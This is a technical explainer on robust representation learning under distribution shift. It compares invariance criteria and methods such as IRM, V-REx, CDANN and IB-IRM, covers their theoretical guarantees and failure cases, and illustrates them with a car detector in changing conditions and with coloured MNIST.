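Ordinary training selects brightness because its average risk is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for shape. But the brightness outputs are too small for the day and too large for the night, so no single scale suits both. Their average squared slope is 0.0196, so if the network must use only one of the two features, shape gives the lower J once λ exceeds about 12. A real network can also mix them. Each training step computes the risk and the slope on a batch from each environment, then changes the encoder to lower J.

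Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares the risks themselves. Its most common version, V-REx, minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e(R^e).$$

The variance of the risks is 0 for shape and 0.0196 for brightness. Each training step is an ordinary gradient step that weights environment e by $1+2\lambda(R^e-\bar R)$, where $R^e$ is the risk in that environment and $\bar R$ is the average risk. For the brightness feature at λ = 10, night gets a weight of 3.8 and day gets −1.8. Because the day weight is negative, the step raises the daytime risk, which also makes the risks more equal.

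V-REx can penalise a code even when its label rule is stable, because it penalises differences in risk between environments. Suppose one code value means "unclear", and half the crops with that value contain a car, both by day and at night. If the value is more common at night, the label rule is unchanged but the risk is higher at night. Federici and colleagues therefore describe V-REx as a mixture of sufficiency and independence. This matters for driving because many night images would be harder even for a detector without shortcuts.

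### Separation: class-conditional alignment

Conditional DANN, or CDANN, changes one input. Its environment classifier receives the true label y along with the code z, so the encoder and label classifier minimise

$$L_{\text{label}}-\lambda L_{\text{env}}(z,y).$$

The wheels in the last row of the first table show how DANN and CDANN differ. Wheels appear in 50% of day crops and 26% of night crops, so DANN pushes the encoder to hide them. In CDANN, the environment classifier also receives the label, and a crop labelled "car" has a 71% chance of being from the day (50 of 70 cars). Seeing wheels doesn't change that probability, so CDANN does not penalise the feature.

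In each training step, the environment classifier first updates on pairs of codes and labels. The encoder and label classifier then update, with the environment classifier's gradient reversed as in DANN. Every environment needs labels, so this method can't use unannotated night recordings, although DANN can.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) also compares images class by class, but does so to capture all the stable features. An IRM-style penalty does not ensure this by itself, because a code with only some of the stable features can still have a stable label rule. The network therefore computes a shared code, which has an IRM-style penalty and one classifier for all environments, and a second code that may hold environment-specific cues. Another penalty discourages statistical dependence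 between the two codes among images of the same class and environment, and a final term trains them to predict the label well together. Under the assumed causal structure, this collects all the stable information in the shared code, which is the only one the model uses after training.

### Three versions of coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built coloured MNIST so that ordinary training would fail on it. The label is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, but random noise flips 25% of the labels. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of training images and 10% of test images. One that uses only the digit's shape is right on 75% of both.

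Federici and colleagues compared this dataset with two variants. In d-CMNIST, the environment changes how often the digits occur. The digits 0–4 make up 60% of the first training environment, 20% of the second and 50% of the test data, and the labels depend on the digits as before. In y-CMNIST, the environment changes the label frequencies by the same amounts, and each digit is drawn according to its label. A driving dataset would shift like d-CMNIST if the scenes changed, and like y-CMNIST if cars became more or less common but looked the same.

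Their measurements show which criterion should work. The table gives the penalty, converted to thousandths of a bit, on a code for the digit and on a code for the colour.

| Dataset (digit / colour) | Independence | Sufficiency | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 0 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 14 |
| d-CMNIST | 91 / 1 | 0 / 24 | 69 / 11 |
| y-CMNIST | 22 / 37 | 69 / 64 | 0 / 10 |

A useful criterion penalises the colour but not the digit. Sufficiency and separation both do this on the original data, but only sufficiency does on d-CMNIST, and only separation does on y-CMNIST. The wrong criterion can even favour the colour, as separation does on d-CMNIST, where it penalises the digit six times as heavily as the colour.

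Federici and colleagues tested the criteria without the approximations that neural networks need by replacing each image with its digit and colour, 20 combinations in all, and computing the information terms exactly. On all three datasets, the criteria predicted to perform best did so, as measured by test cross-entropy, which penalises misplaced confidence as well as wrong predictions.

Networks trained on the images did not always match the exact results for their criteria. On the original dataset, most methods came close. On d-CMNIST, DANN and CDANN also performed as their criteria implied, so they did no better than an information bottleneck that ignores environments. IRM should have done best there but ended far from the optimum. On y-CMNIST, CDANN had the right criterion but performed poorly because its adversarial training was unstable. V-REx had a better trade-off between training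 and test error than the bottleneck.

Federici and colleagues say IRM failed because a zero slope does not guarantee a stable label rule and because the penalty's gradient becomes too small to change the encoder. Larger batches made the gradient less noisy but no larger. CDANN improved when its environment classifier had more updates per encoder update. The main experiments used 64 classifier updates per encoder update, which takes a lot of computation. The penalties in the table are tiny, so small batches may not estimate them reliably. IRM and V-REx used batches of 4,096 images, compared with 256 for the other methods.

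Even with a suitable criterion, the form of the penalty affects how much of the shortcut remains. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a small model in which the weight on a feature is the product of two trained parameters. After training, the size of that weight is

$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\;|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{k+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

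Here a measures how well the feature predicts the label, γ measures how much it varies between environments, μ is the strength of ordinary weight decay, and k is the curvature of the prediction loss. A large enough finite value of λ₂, the strength of a penalty on one of the two parameters, removes the shortcut completely, whereas increasing λ₄, the strength of a penalty on their product, only shrinks it.

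By this analysis, matching the average codes can eliminate a shortcut, while V-REx and covariance-only CORAL leave some of it at any finite penalty strength. Experiments on synthetic data gave the same result. In those experiments, DANN's results also varied widely between random seeds, and IRM's shortcut weight rose and fell as λ grew. The penalties began to damage stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. These are small controlled models, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to a car detector.

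No penalty helps if the shortcut has the same relationship to the label in every training environment. Federici and colleagues return to the cows and camels example and suppose that, at every training location, all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand. The background then predicts the label perfectly at all of these locations and satisfies both sufficiency and separation, so no value of λ removes it.

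### Learning without environment labels

Sorting images into environments is difficult when conditions change gradually. As daylight fades during a drive, no obvious frame marks the change from day to night. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the order in which the data were collected instead of separate environments. The method (DRM) trains the encoder so that a distribution-shift detector finds no change when given the codes in that order.

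For each new code, the detector computes the distance to its nearest neighbour in the sequence so far and ranks it among the other codes' distances. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If the table under a robot's camera changes colour, the next codes lie far from all earlier ones and rank near the top. The detector starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the ranks are not uniform. If the data do not shift, the chance that the capital ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%, so a large capital is evidence of a shift.

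DRM adds the average capital over a sequence of T examples to the prediction loss:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t+\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde S_t.$$

The tilde marks a smoothed version of the capital, because gradients cannot pass through exact minima and rankings. In each training step, the network encodes a sequence in its original order, computes the capital, and changes the encoder to reduce both terms. DRM compares all codes, so it resembles the independence methods but uses time instead of the environment label. A second version compares only codes with the same target label, which resembles separation.

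The data must therefore stay in order, and the training data must already show the shift, at least mildly. Majumdar tested the same-label version on 2,000 coloured MNIST images whose colour disagreed with the label in 10% of the first half, 40% of the second half and 90% of the test data. DRM did about as well as IRM, although only IRM was given the point where the rate changed.

In a simpler task with two input numbers, the shortcut's error rate rose smoothly from 0 to 30% during training and was 90% in the test. Majumdar reports that DRM nearly reached the 75% accuracy possible without the shortcut. His tests of other settings were less favourable, with average test accuracies between 51% and 72%, including 63% for the one with the main experiment's penalty weight and sequence length. Guessing would give 50%, so the method does not yet look dependable even on this task.

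In the third experiment, which is closer to perception in practice, a simulated robot learned to place a block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations, with the colours of the table and bowl changing slightly after each hundred. When tested on a new combination of colours that differed much more, the robot performed far worse with ordinary training but remained reliable with DRM. However, all the colour changes were in the green and blue channels, and Majumdar notes that a code insensitive to those channels could still fail when the red channel changes. A weak shift detector can also miss a change that matters, and the computation needed to compare all codes grows with the square of the sequence length.

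DRM is also unsuitable when the label rule is stable but the features drift. With the wheels on a quiet night, for example, the detector in both versions of the method registers a shift, and training penalises a feature that would have kept working.

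## Under what conditions is robustness guaranteed?

No method can be robust to every conceivable shift, because for any classifier there could be a new environment where every label is the opposite of its prediction, making its error 100%. Ahuja and colleagues start from this observation. A theorem that guarantees robustness therefore has to restrict which environments may occur. The goal can then be to find the classifier with the lowest error in the worst permitted environment, which is stricter than requiring good accuracy on average.

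### Linear regression: enough different environments

The most generous guarantee applies when the label is a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that in every environment

$$Y=w\cdot Z_{\text{stable}}+\varepsilon,\qquad X=S(Z_{\text{stable}},Z_{\text{shortcut}}).$$

The guarantee requires that the weights w and the invertible matrix S, which mixes the features into the input, stay fixed. The noise ε must have zero mean, be independent of the stable features and have a variance below some limit. Everything else may change, including the range of values that the features take.

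Suppose the input has d dimensions and there are more than 2d training environments in general position. Then every IRM solution that uses at least one feature has an average squared error no higher than the noise limit, in any new environment.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) compares the best weights across environments. In a small example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is a stable feature plus noise, and the shortcut is the label plus further noise. The stable feature and the label noise both have variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other.

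| Features used | Best weights, variance 1 | Best weights, variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable only | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut only | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Stable and shortcut | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.33 and 0.67 |

Only the stable feature has the same best weight in both environments. With more inputs, a mixture of stable and shortcut features could also happen to have the same best weights in a few environments. Each extra environment adds equations that such a mixture must satisfy, and general position means roughly that these equations do not repeat one another. An input of 1,000 numbers requires more than 2,000 environments.

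The theorem does not require support overlap, because the model is a straight line. For example, training distances between 10 and 50 metres determine the slope, and the same slope applies at 200 metres.

### Linear classification: the stable features must overlap

A class label gives less information than a number because it only shows which side of a boundary an example is on. In the classification model of Ahuja and colleagues, the true label is 1 if $w\cdot Z_{\text{stable}}\geq 0$ and 0 otherwise. Random noise then flips it with probability q, which is below one half, the same in every environment and independent of all features. The lowest achievable error is q in every environment.

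They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this error if the stable features in training are bounded and leave a gap on either side of the boundary. Two boundaries that fit the training data equally well are enough to show this. Suppose a crop has two stable scores, a for the outline and b for surface detail, and the true rule is "car if a + b is at least 0". In clear weather, cars score between 0.5 and 1.5 on both, and empty roads score between −1.5 and −0.5 on both. The rule "car if a + 2b is at least 0" classifies all these crops the same way. If fog then removes the surface detail from a car, so that it scores a = 1 and b = −0.8, the first rule gives 0.2 ("car") and the second gives −0.6 ("no car"). The training data would be the same under either rule, so no algorithm can determine which one is true.

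The general proof works by tilting the boundary slightly. Suppose w has length 1, every training point is at least c from the boundary, and none is farther than r from the origin. Then adding any vector of length up to c/(2r) to w leaves every training point on the correct side, so infinitely many rules fit the training data. A new environment could consist entirely of points where the chosen rule and the true one disagree, and the error there would be 1 − q. Adding more environments with crops from the same two regions would not prevent this.

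The problem disappears under support overlap of the stable features, which means that every combination of stable scores in the new crops also occurred in training. All the candidate rules then agree on the new crops, so any of them will work. The scores must have occurred together in training. In the example, a = 1 and b = −0.8 both occurred, but never in the same crop.

If every combination of stable and shortcut values occurred in training, ordinary training and IRM both reach the error q, even with a classifier that uses the shortcut. For example, the earlier classifier that adds half the shadow bit to the shape bit would still be right if the shadow disagreed with the shape 90% of the time. It fails only when the shadow takes a new value. IRM cannot exclude this classifier, even with infinitely many training environments that have different shadow rates, because the classifier makes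 no errors in any of them and so counts as optimal in all.

### Fully informative stable features: a bottleneck suffices

Stable features are fully informative if the rest of the image adds no further information about the label. In this case, Ahuja and colleagues prove that ordinary training with a bottleneck penalty (IB-ERM) reaches the error q even if the shortcut takes new values. The stable features must still overlap in support, and the shortcut in training must be a linear function of the stable features plus independent, bounded, zero-mean noise.

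Suppose the shape s is 1 for a car and −1 for an empty road, and the shadow measurement is s + n, where the noise n lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A classifier that adds half the shadow to the shape outputs

$$s+0.5(s+n)=1.5s+0.5n.$$

Replacing n with its mean of zero leaves 1.5s, which has the same sign on every crop. It also has lower entropy, because adding independent noise to a variable raises its entropy. The classifier with the lowest entropy among the most accurate ones therefore puts no weight on the shadow. The same argument holds for many features, since a linear classifier that is correct for every value of the noise is also correct at the noise's average.

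The independence of the noise matters because, if n depended on s, some combinations of the two might never occur, and correct predictions on the rest would not guarantee a correct prediction at the average. The objective must also cap the training error at exactly q, since with a looser cap, minimizing entropy could reduce accuracy.

In the two-bit shadow example, gradient descent on the ordinary loss also shrinks the shadow's weight relative to the shape's, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that if the shadow agrees with the shape 90% of the time, this ratio is still at least 0.09 under the ordinary loss when training with the bottleneck has already brought it below 0.001.

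### Partially informative stable features: IRM is needed

Stable features are partially informative when something else in the image adds information about the label. This happens when a shortcut depends on the label itself, including its noise, as in the earlier XOR example. Dropping the shortcut lowers training accuracy, so ordinary training keeps it with or without a bottleneck. Only comparing environments shows that the shortcut's relation to the label varies. For linear regression with more than 2d environments in general position, IRM succeeds in this case and IB-ERM fails.

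One dataset can contain both kinds of shortcut. Suppose the labelling software also leaves a faint mark on most crops that an annotator has called "car", including those the annotator got wrong. Suppose too that the share of marked crops differs between cities. IRM excludes the mark because its relation to the label varies, but it allows the shadow, which the bottleneck removes. Since the bottleneck alone would keep the mark, Ahuja and colleagues combine the two methods in IB-IRM. Among the predictors that satisfy IRM's condition and have a low enough average error, IB-IRM selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy. The error limit is needed because a constant output has the lowest entropy of all.

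The table lists the methods with a guarantee under these linear models. The guarantee in the third row holds under the assumption that the stable features are bounded, with a gap between the classes.

| Task | Stable features | Features with support overlap | Methods with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | fully informative | none | ordinary training, IRM, IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Regression | partially informative | none | IRM, IB-IRM |
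| Classification | either | none | no method |
| Classification | fully informative | stable only | IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Classification | partially informative | stable only | IB-IRM |
| Classification | fully informative | stable and shortcut | ordinary training, IRM, IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Classification | partially informative | stable and shortcut | IRM, IB-IRM |

IB-IRM appears wherever any method does, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when a developer does not know which kind of data they have.

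### How the methods did in tests

Ahuja and colleagues tested the four methods on linear unit tests, small synthetic problems that Aubin and colleagues published in 2021. Example 1 is a regression problem with partially informative stable features. Example 2 imitates the cows and camels problem, with fully informative animal features that are 100 times smaller than the background features. Example 3 is a classification problem with partially informative features, in which the shortcut points in a random direction in each environment. The oracle was trained on data with shuffled shortcut features, so it could not learn to use them. The scores are for three training environments.

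| Test | Ordinary training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, squared error | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 2, error rate | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 3, error rate | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The first two rows fit the theory. In Example 2, ordinary training and IRM are barely better than guessing, and the bottleneck removes the error. In Example 1, IRM does best, even with three environments, fewer than its theorem requires. In Example 3, every method is close to guessing, although the oracle shows that the stable features allow an error of 1%.

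With six environments, IRM's error on Example 3 fell to 0.14, but IB-IRM's error on Example 2 rose from 0.00 to 0.43, while IB-ERM's stayed at 0.02. The combined method, IB-IRM, can therefore lose the benefit of its bottleneck even on a problem where the bottleneck alone works. It was not the safest choice in practice, even though it has a guarantee in every case where any method has one.

Results with neural networks are weaker still. In the original coloured MNIST, the colour depends on the noisy label, so the digit is only partially informative. IRM reached 67.0% accuracy and IB-IRM 67.7%, against 16.8% for ordinary training. IB-ERM reached 50.2%, no better than guessing. However, Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using data from the test environment. When they chose them using only training environments, all four methods scored below 20%, so the training data were not enough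 to find the settings that lead to a robust solution.

In a second version, the task is to name the digit, so the digit is fully informative. Each digit has a usual colour in training, but the test colours are random. The bottleneck raised accuracy from 60.3% to 71.8%, as the theory would suggest, but the oracle reached 99.0%. IB-ERM also did best on two photograph datasets treated as fully informative. On wild animals at a new camera site, its accuracy was 56.4%, against 49.8% for ordinary training. On objects with recoloured backgrounds, it was 31.7%, against 22.7%.

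### Nonlinear models

Images are not linear mixtures of shape and shadow. Ahuja and colleagues suggest recovering the underlying features from the image before applying their linear methods, but they note that current techniques for recovering those features need strong assumptions about how the features depend on one another.

Koyama and Yamaguchi prove a guarantee that also covers nonlinear models. It requires a feature whose relationship to the label is the same in all permitted environments. It also requires what they call controllability, which means that every permitted environment has a modified version, also permitted, in which the rest of the image doesn't help predict the label once this feature is known. In their example, a dog photographed on grass could be photographed again in front of a green screen, in a studio with the same wind and light. The dog would look the same, but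 the background would no longer help identify it. The best classifier based on the dog's appearance does equally well in both places, and no classifier can beat it in the studio, so none has a lower worst-case error.

If, in addition, every stable feature is a function of one common stable feature, that common feature has the most information about the label of any stable feature. Training can then aim for the most informative representation with a stable label rule. However, the theorem requires the label rule to be stable in all environments, and a developer can check this only in the training environments.

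The right target also depends on how the data arose, as the earlier wheels examples showed. Behnam and Wang (2026) argue in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that different causal structures call for incompatible criteria, and that enforcing the wrong one discards predictive information. They propose selecting among independence, sufficiency and separation during training, by favouring the criterion that a predictive representation can satisfy. Their guarantee for this selection assumes that the distributions of the inputs, of the inputs given the label, and of the label given the inputs all vary between training environments. Two cities with the same labelling rules and similar traffic might not differ enough to meet this assumption.

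### A necessary and sufficient condition

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) examines which representations are good enough whatever classifier the developer trains on them. In its idealised setting, the developer has unlimited data from one environment and may use any function of the representation as a classifier. Several classifiers can be equally good in that environment, and the developer might choose the one that does worst in another. A representation is optimal if even this classifier does as well in the other environment as the best classifier trained there on the original images.

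The theorem makes two main assumptions about the shift. First, the best prediction for a given image is the same in every environment where the image occurs. If we score predictions only as right or wrong, the most likely label must stay the same, but its probability may change. Second, the same set of best predictions occurs in every environment. For the car detector, each environment must have some crops where the best prediction is "car" and some where it is "no car". An environment with only empty roads would violate this assumption, and a detector could not learn what a car looks like from it.

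Under these assumptions, a representation is optimal if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

- One classifier that uses only the codes achieves the lowest possible error in all environments at once.
- Every code that occurs in one environment also occurs in all the others.

The conditions are sufficient. A classifier that is optimal on clear days gives the best prediction for every code that occurs on clear days. Foggy crops have no other codes (the second condition), and the best prediction for each code is the same in fog (the first condition), so the classifier is also optimal in fog.

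Both conditions are also necessary. If the codes lack information needed for the best prediction, no classifier can restore it. If some code occurs only in fog, a classifier that is wrong on that code can still be perfect on clear days, so the clear-day data give no reason to reject it.

The second condition is weaker than feature matching because it allows codes to be more common in one environment than in another, as long as they occur in both. It therefore allows the wheels feature described earlier, which feature matching would penalise. The brightness feature meets the second condition but fails the first.

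An optimal representation always exists under these assumptions, because the encoder could output the best prediction. But finding that encoder means solving the task in every environment, including the new one.

### Why some knowledge of the target is necessary

Ruan and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" result for representations chosen from one training environment alone and then used in environments whose images never occurred in training. For every such environment where the chosen representation does better than a constant code, it does worse than a constant code in many other permitted environments.

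The proof starts with an environment where the detector beats a constant classifier and constructs one where it does worse. Suppose 60% of the clear-day crops are empty, so a classifier with a constant code always answers "no car". To beat this classifier in fog, the clear-day detector must answer "car" for at least one foggy crop. Now suppose that crop makes up 90% of the data in another environment and its correct label is "no car", while the other 10% are ordinary clear-day crops. The detector is wrong on at least 90% of this data. The constant classifier is wrong only on the clear-day crops with cars, which make up 4%. This environment satisfies the assumptions about the shift because the foggy crop never occurred in training, so its label is unconstrained.

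Nobody expects to drive through such an environment, but the result means that clear-day data alone cannot justify trusting a detector in fog. It does not predict that the detector will do badly in real fog. Unlabelled foggy recordings, a realistic fog simulation, or pre-training on captioned images can help supply the missing justification. Ruan and colleagues use the last of these.

An experiment on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, tested how much target data matters. An encoder was trained on labelled images from all four styles, and a search then found the worst classifier that still fitted a single style. On another style, the average log-likelihood of this classifier's predictions was −0.8, where 0 would be perfect. When the encoder's training data did not include the target style, the average fell to −4.2. Because the test searches for bad classifiers,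 the gap does not show how much performance an ordinary developer would lose. In a more realistic version with all styles available to the encoder, adding a penalty that encourages matching codes across styles raised accuracy only from 95.9% to 96.7%.

Ruan and colleagues expect that restricting the permitted classifiers would weaken the support condition. This happens in linear regression, because the straight line determines the predictions outside the training range. But in linear classification, restricting the classifiers to linear rules is not always enough.

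### Do driving images meet the assumptions?

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled images have fully informative stable features, because people label the object and ignore the background. They see an exception when the object is blurred and the annotator has to rely on its surroundings. Driving data probably contain both cases. A nearby car on a clear day is recognisable from its shape alone. When a distant car is only a few grey pixels in fog, an annotator may label it as a car because it is in a traffic lane. A bottleneck may therefore suffice for nearby cars but not for distant ones, even within the same image.

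The classification theorems require support overlap in the combination of stable features, not in the images themselves. The images almost never overlap, since no clear-day image has the pixel values of a foggy one. In thin fog, a nearby car may have the same outline and contrast as a more distant car on a hazy training day, so the features can still overlap. In thick fog, the outline may still be visible while the surface detail is fainter than in any training image of a car. Overlap then fails as it does in the two-boundary example, where no algorithm has a guarantee.

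A new camera may or may not keep the stable features within the training range. If it only adds a colour tint, the colours leave that range but the shapes stay within it. Under the linear model with fully informative shapes, training with a bottleneck is then guaranteed to be robust, while ordinary training and IRM are not. A fisheye lens bends the outlines of cars into shapes that an ordinary lens never produced, so the stable features may also leave the training range.

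The linear theorems also assume that the same matrix S turns features into inputs in every environment. A camera is part of that process, so changing the camera can change S. Treating the lens and colour response as additional features would keep the process the same across environments but make it nonlinear, because a lens changes the position of every pixel and a colour response multiplies brightness.

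Whether the best prediction for an input stays the same across conditions depends on how much of the scene the model receives. For a small crop like the earlier grey smudge, it doesn't, because the best label differs between clear days and fog. If the model receives the whole image, the fog is visible, so no image can come from both conditions. The assumption then holds, but only because the two sets of images don't overlap, and the encoder has to create all the overlap between their codes.

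A developer with unlabelled foggy recordings can check whether the codes for those recordings fall among the clear-day codes. Exact matches are rare when a code has hundreds of numbers, so the developer must decide how close is close enough. The check also cannot detect an encoder that gives cars in fog the codes of empty clear-day roads. Only labels would expose that error.

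## Why can training miss a stable feature that exists?

IRM's guarantees apply to exact solutions of its objective, given enough environments and unlimited data. Real training falls short of these conditions in several ways, and each can leave the model relying on a shortcut even when every image also contains a stable feature.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives how many training environments IRM needs for classification. In its model, every feature is a Gaussian variable whose mean changes sign with the label. The means and variances of the stable features are the same in every environment, while those of the shortcut features vary. If the image is a linear mixture of these features, then, apart from degenerate cases, IRM's optimal solution uses only the stable features if and only if there are more training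 environments than shortcut features.

An example with two environments and two shortcut features is enough to show why training can miss a stable feature. The table gives invented average scores for crops that contain a car. Crops of empty road have the same averages with the opposite sign, and each score has a variance of 1.

| Environment | Shadow score | Lights score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
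| Day | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Night | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Neither shortcut score has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does, so the sum satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. Suppose a stable outline score also exists and averages 0.5 for cars in both environments. A classifier that uses only the outline misclassifies 31% of crops. Adding the sum lowers the error to 16%, so IRM selects the classifier that uses both. If a new environment reverses both shortcuts, that classifier misclassifies 68% of crops, while the outline-only classifier still misclassifies 31%.

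A third environment would show that the sum of the two shortcut scores is not a stable feature. If both scores averaged 0.3 at dusk, the same sum would be weaker evidence for a car at dusk than by day, and no other weighting of the two scores would work in all three environments.

This requirement is milder than the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' regression theorem because it depends on the number of shortcut features, not the number of input dimensions. It is still hard to meet. In this model, a carmaker with recordings from 30 combinations of city and weather could rule out at most 29 shortcut features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more shortcut features than environments. Gaussian features can take any value in any environment, so a lack of support overlap doesn't cause this failure.

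With nonlinear encoders, even a large number of environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's penalty and still relies on shortcuts elsewhere:

1. Around the average shortcut features of each class in each training environment, draw a ball large enough to contain almost all of that class's examples.
2. Inside the balls, let the encoder output only the stable features.
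3. Outside the balls, let it output all features, and combine them with the weights that ordinary training would choose.

With 1,000 shortcut features of variance 1, and balls whose radius is 1.22 times the typical distance of an example from its centre, the paper's bound implies that fewer than 3 training examples in 100 trillion fall outside the balls. The penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so no realistic dataset would reveal the problem. If there are ten training environments and a new environment is centred at least 4.3 times that typical distance from every ball's centre, more than 99.9% of the new examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on about 97% of the new examples. The same construction defeats V-REx.

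The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the example needs environments that barely overlap, so that the encoder can memorise where each one lies. The obvious remedy is to train on environments that cover the whole range of conditions, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ordinary training would then do just as well as invariance-based training.

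### How a shortcut passes the IRMv1 test

IRM requires the best output for every code value to be the same in all environments, but IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. An output that is too high for one code value can therefore offset one that is too low for another.

Kamath and colleagues show this with two bits. In terms of the car detector, suppose a shape bit is wrong for 10% of crops in every environment, and a brightness bit is wrong for 20% by day and 25% at night. The label is +1 for a car and −1 for an empty road. Let $a$ be the output when both bits indicate a car, and $b$ the output when only the shape bit does. The other two outputs are −a and −b. If the brightness bit is wrong at rate $r$, IRMv1's slope is zero when

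$$a^2(0.9-0.8r)+b^2(0.1+0.8r)=a(0.9-r)+b(r-0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $r$, so a pair of outputs that satisfies the equation at two rates satisfies it at every rate. There are four such pairs. Two of them, a = b = 0 and a = b = 0.8, do not depend on brightness. The other two are a = 0.96 with b = 0.29, and a = 0.29 with b = 0.96.

The pair 0.96 and 0.29 violates IRM's own condition. When the bits disagree and the shape indicates a car, the average label is 0.38 by day and 0.50 at night, so no single output is best in both. IRMv1 accepts the pair because 0.96 is slightly too high, which offsets 0.29 being too low. It selects this pair over the shape-only solution because the pair has a lower training loss. The table gives half the mean squared error.

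| Predictor | Day (20% wrong) | Night (25% wrong) | Brightness reversed (90% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training in the reversed environment. Adding more environments with rates below 28% would not change the solution it finds. It would find the shape-only solution only if the average rate were between about 29% and 71%.

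The damage in this example is limited to confidence. All three predictors follow the shape bit for yes-or-no answers, so each is wrong on 10% of crops everywhere. The extra solutions also exist only when the shape bit is wrong less than about 15% of the time. The original coloured MNIST did not expose the flaw because its rate is 25%. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured MNIST images with the new rates, IRMv1 performed about as well as ordinary training, which it had clearly outperformed on the original rates.

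Sampling noise can also make training miss a stable feature. With a shape error of 25% in all three training environments and brightness errors of 10%, 20% and 30%, IRMv1's exact condition leads to the shape-only predictor. When Kamath and colleagues moved these six rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, the only remaining solution was to output zero for every image. A moderate penalty tolerates such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

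Even exact IRM can select the wrong stable feature. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each have a stable label rule, but one of them is sometimes neutral, meaning it gives no information about the label. If it is rarely neutral in training, it gives the lower training loss, so IRM selects it. In a new environment where it is almost always neutral, its loss rises to 0.50, the same as always predicting zero, while the other feature's loss stays at 0.47. A car's surface detail might be such a feature if fog often hides it.

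Changing the penalty or how training enforces it can recover some of the lost performance. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results on a variant of coloured MNIST where ordinary training had a test loss of 0.73 and an oracle had 0.24. IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 with one optimisation scheme, the same as always predicting 50%, and 0.47 with another. A different penalty, MRI-v1, reached 0.29 with the second scheme.

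### Environments that differ too little

Thirty recordings of similar sunny afternoons provide little evidence about which features are shortcuts. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a separation parameter, γ, to measure how much environments differ. They compare the average of each shortcut feature across environments, among examples with the same stable features. γ is the largest difference for any shortcut feature, averaged over the stable features as a root mean square. If the shadow score averages 0.9 in one city and 0.5 in another whatever the stable features are, and no other shortcut differs more, γ is 0.4.

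They derive a sample threshold for a linear Gaussian model in which the label affects the shortcut features by a different amount in each environment. There are $d$ feature dimensions, of which $k$ are stable, and $|E|$ environments. The number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

$$n^*\;\propto\;\frac{k(d-k)}{|E|\,\gamma^2}.$$

Specifying which directions in the feature space are stable takes k(d−k) numbers. With fewer than n*/2 examples, every method has a large error in the worst case. With more than 2n* examples, at least one method has a squared error that falls in proportion to 1/n.

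Doubling γ cuts the data needed to a quarter. With 20 dimensions, 4 of them stable, and 20 environments, the formula gives 80 examples per environment at γ = 0.2 and 20 at γ = 0.4, each multiplied by an unspecified constant. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same. At γ = 0, no amount of data is enough, as with the cows that always stand on grass.

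The threshold assumes that environments differ in every shortcut direction. Large differences in shadows do not help expose a brightness shortcut that is the same everywhere. The assumption requires at least one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions, which means 17 environments in the example. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same count. Zhou and colleagues used only 4 environments in their main synthetic experiments with these dimensions, so those experiments illustrate the trend but do not test the theorem. In one such comparison, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features found from 20% to 100%.

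They also trained on small samples of coloured MNIST with γ = 0.4. The oracle received greyscale images, and another network received coloured images but had a training term that suppressed colour.

| Method | Accuracy, 500 images | Accuracy, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale oracle | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Colour suppression | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary training | 69.0% | 90.0% |

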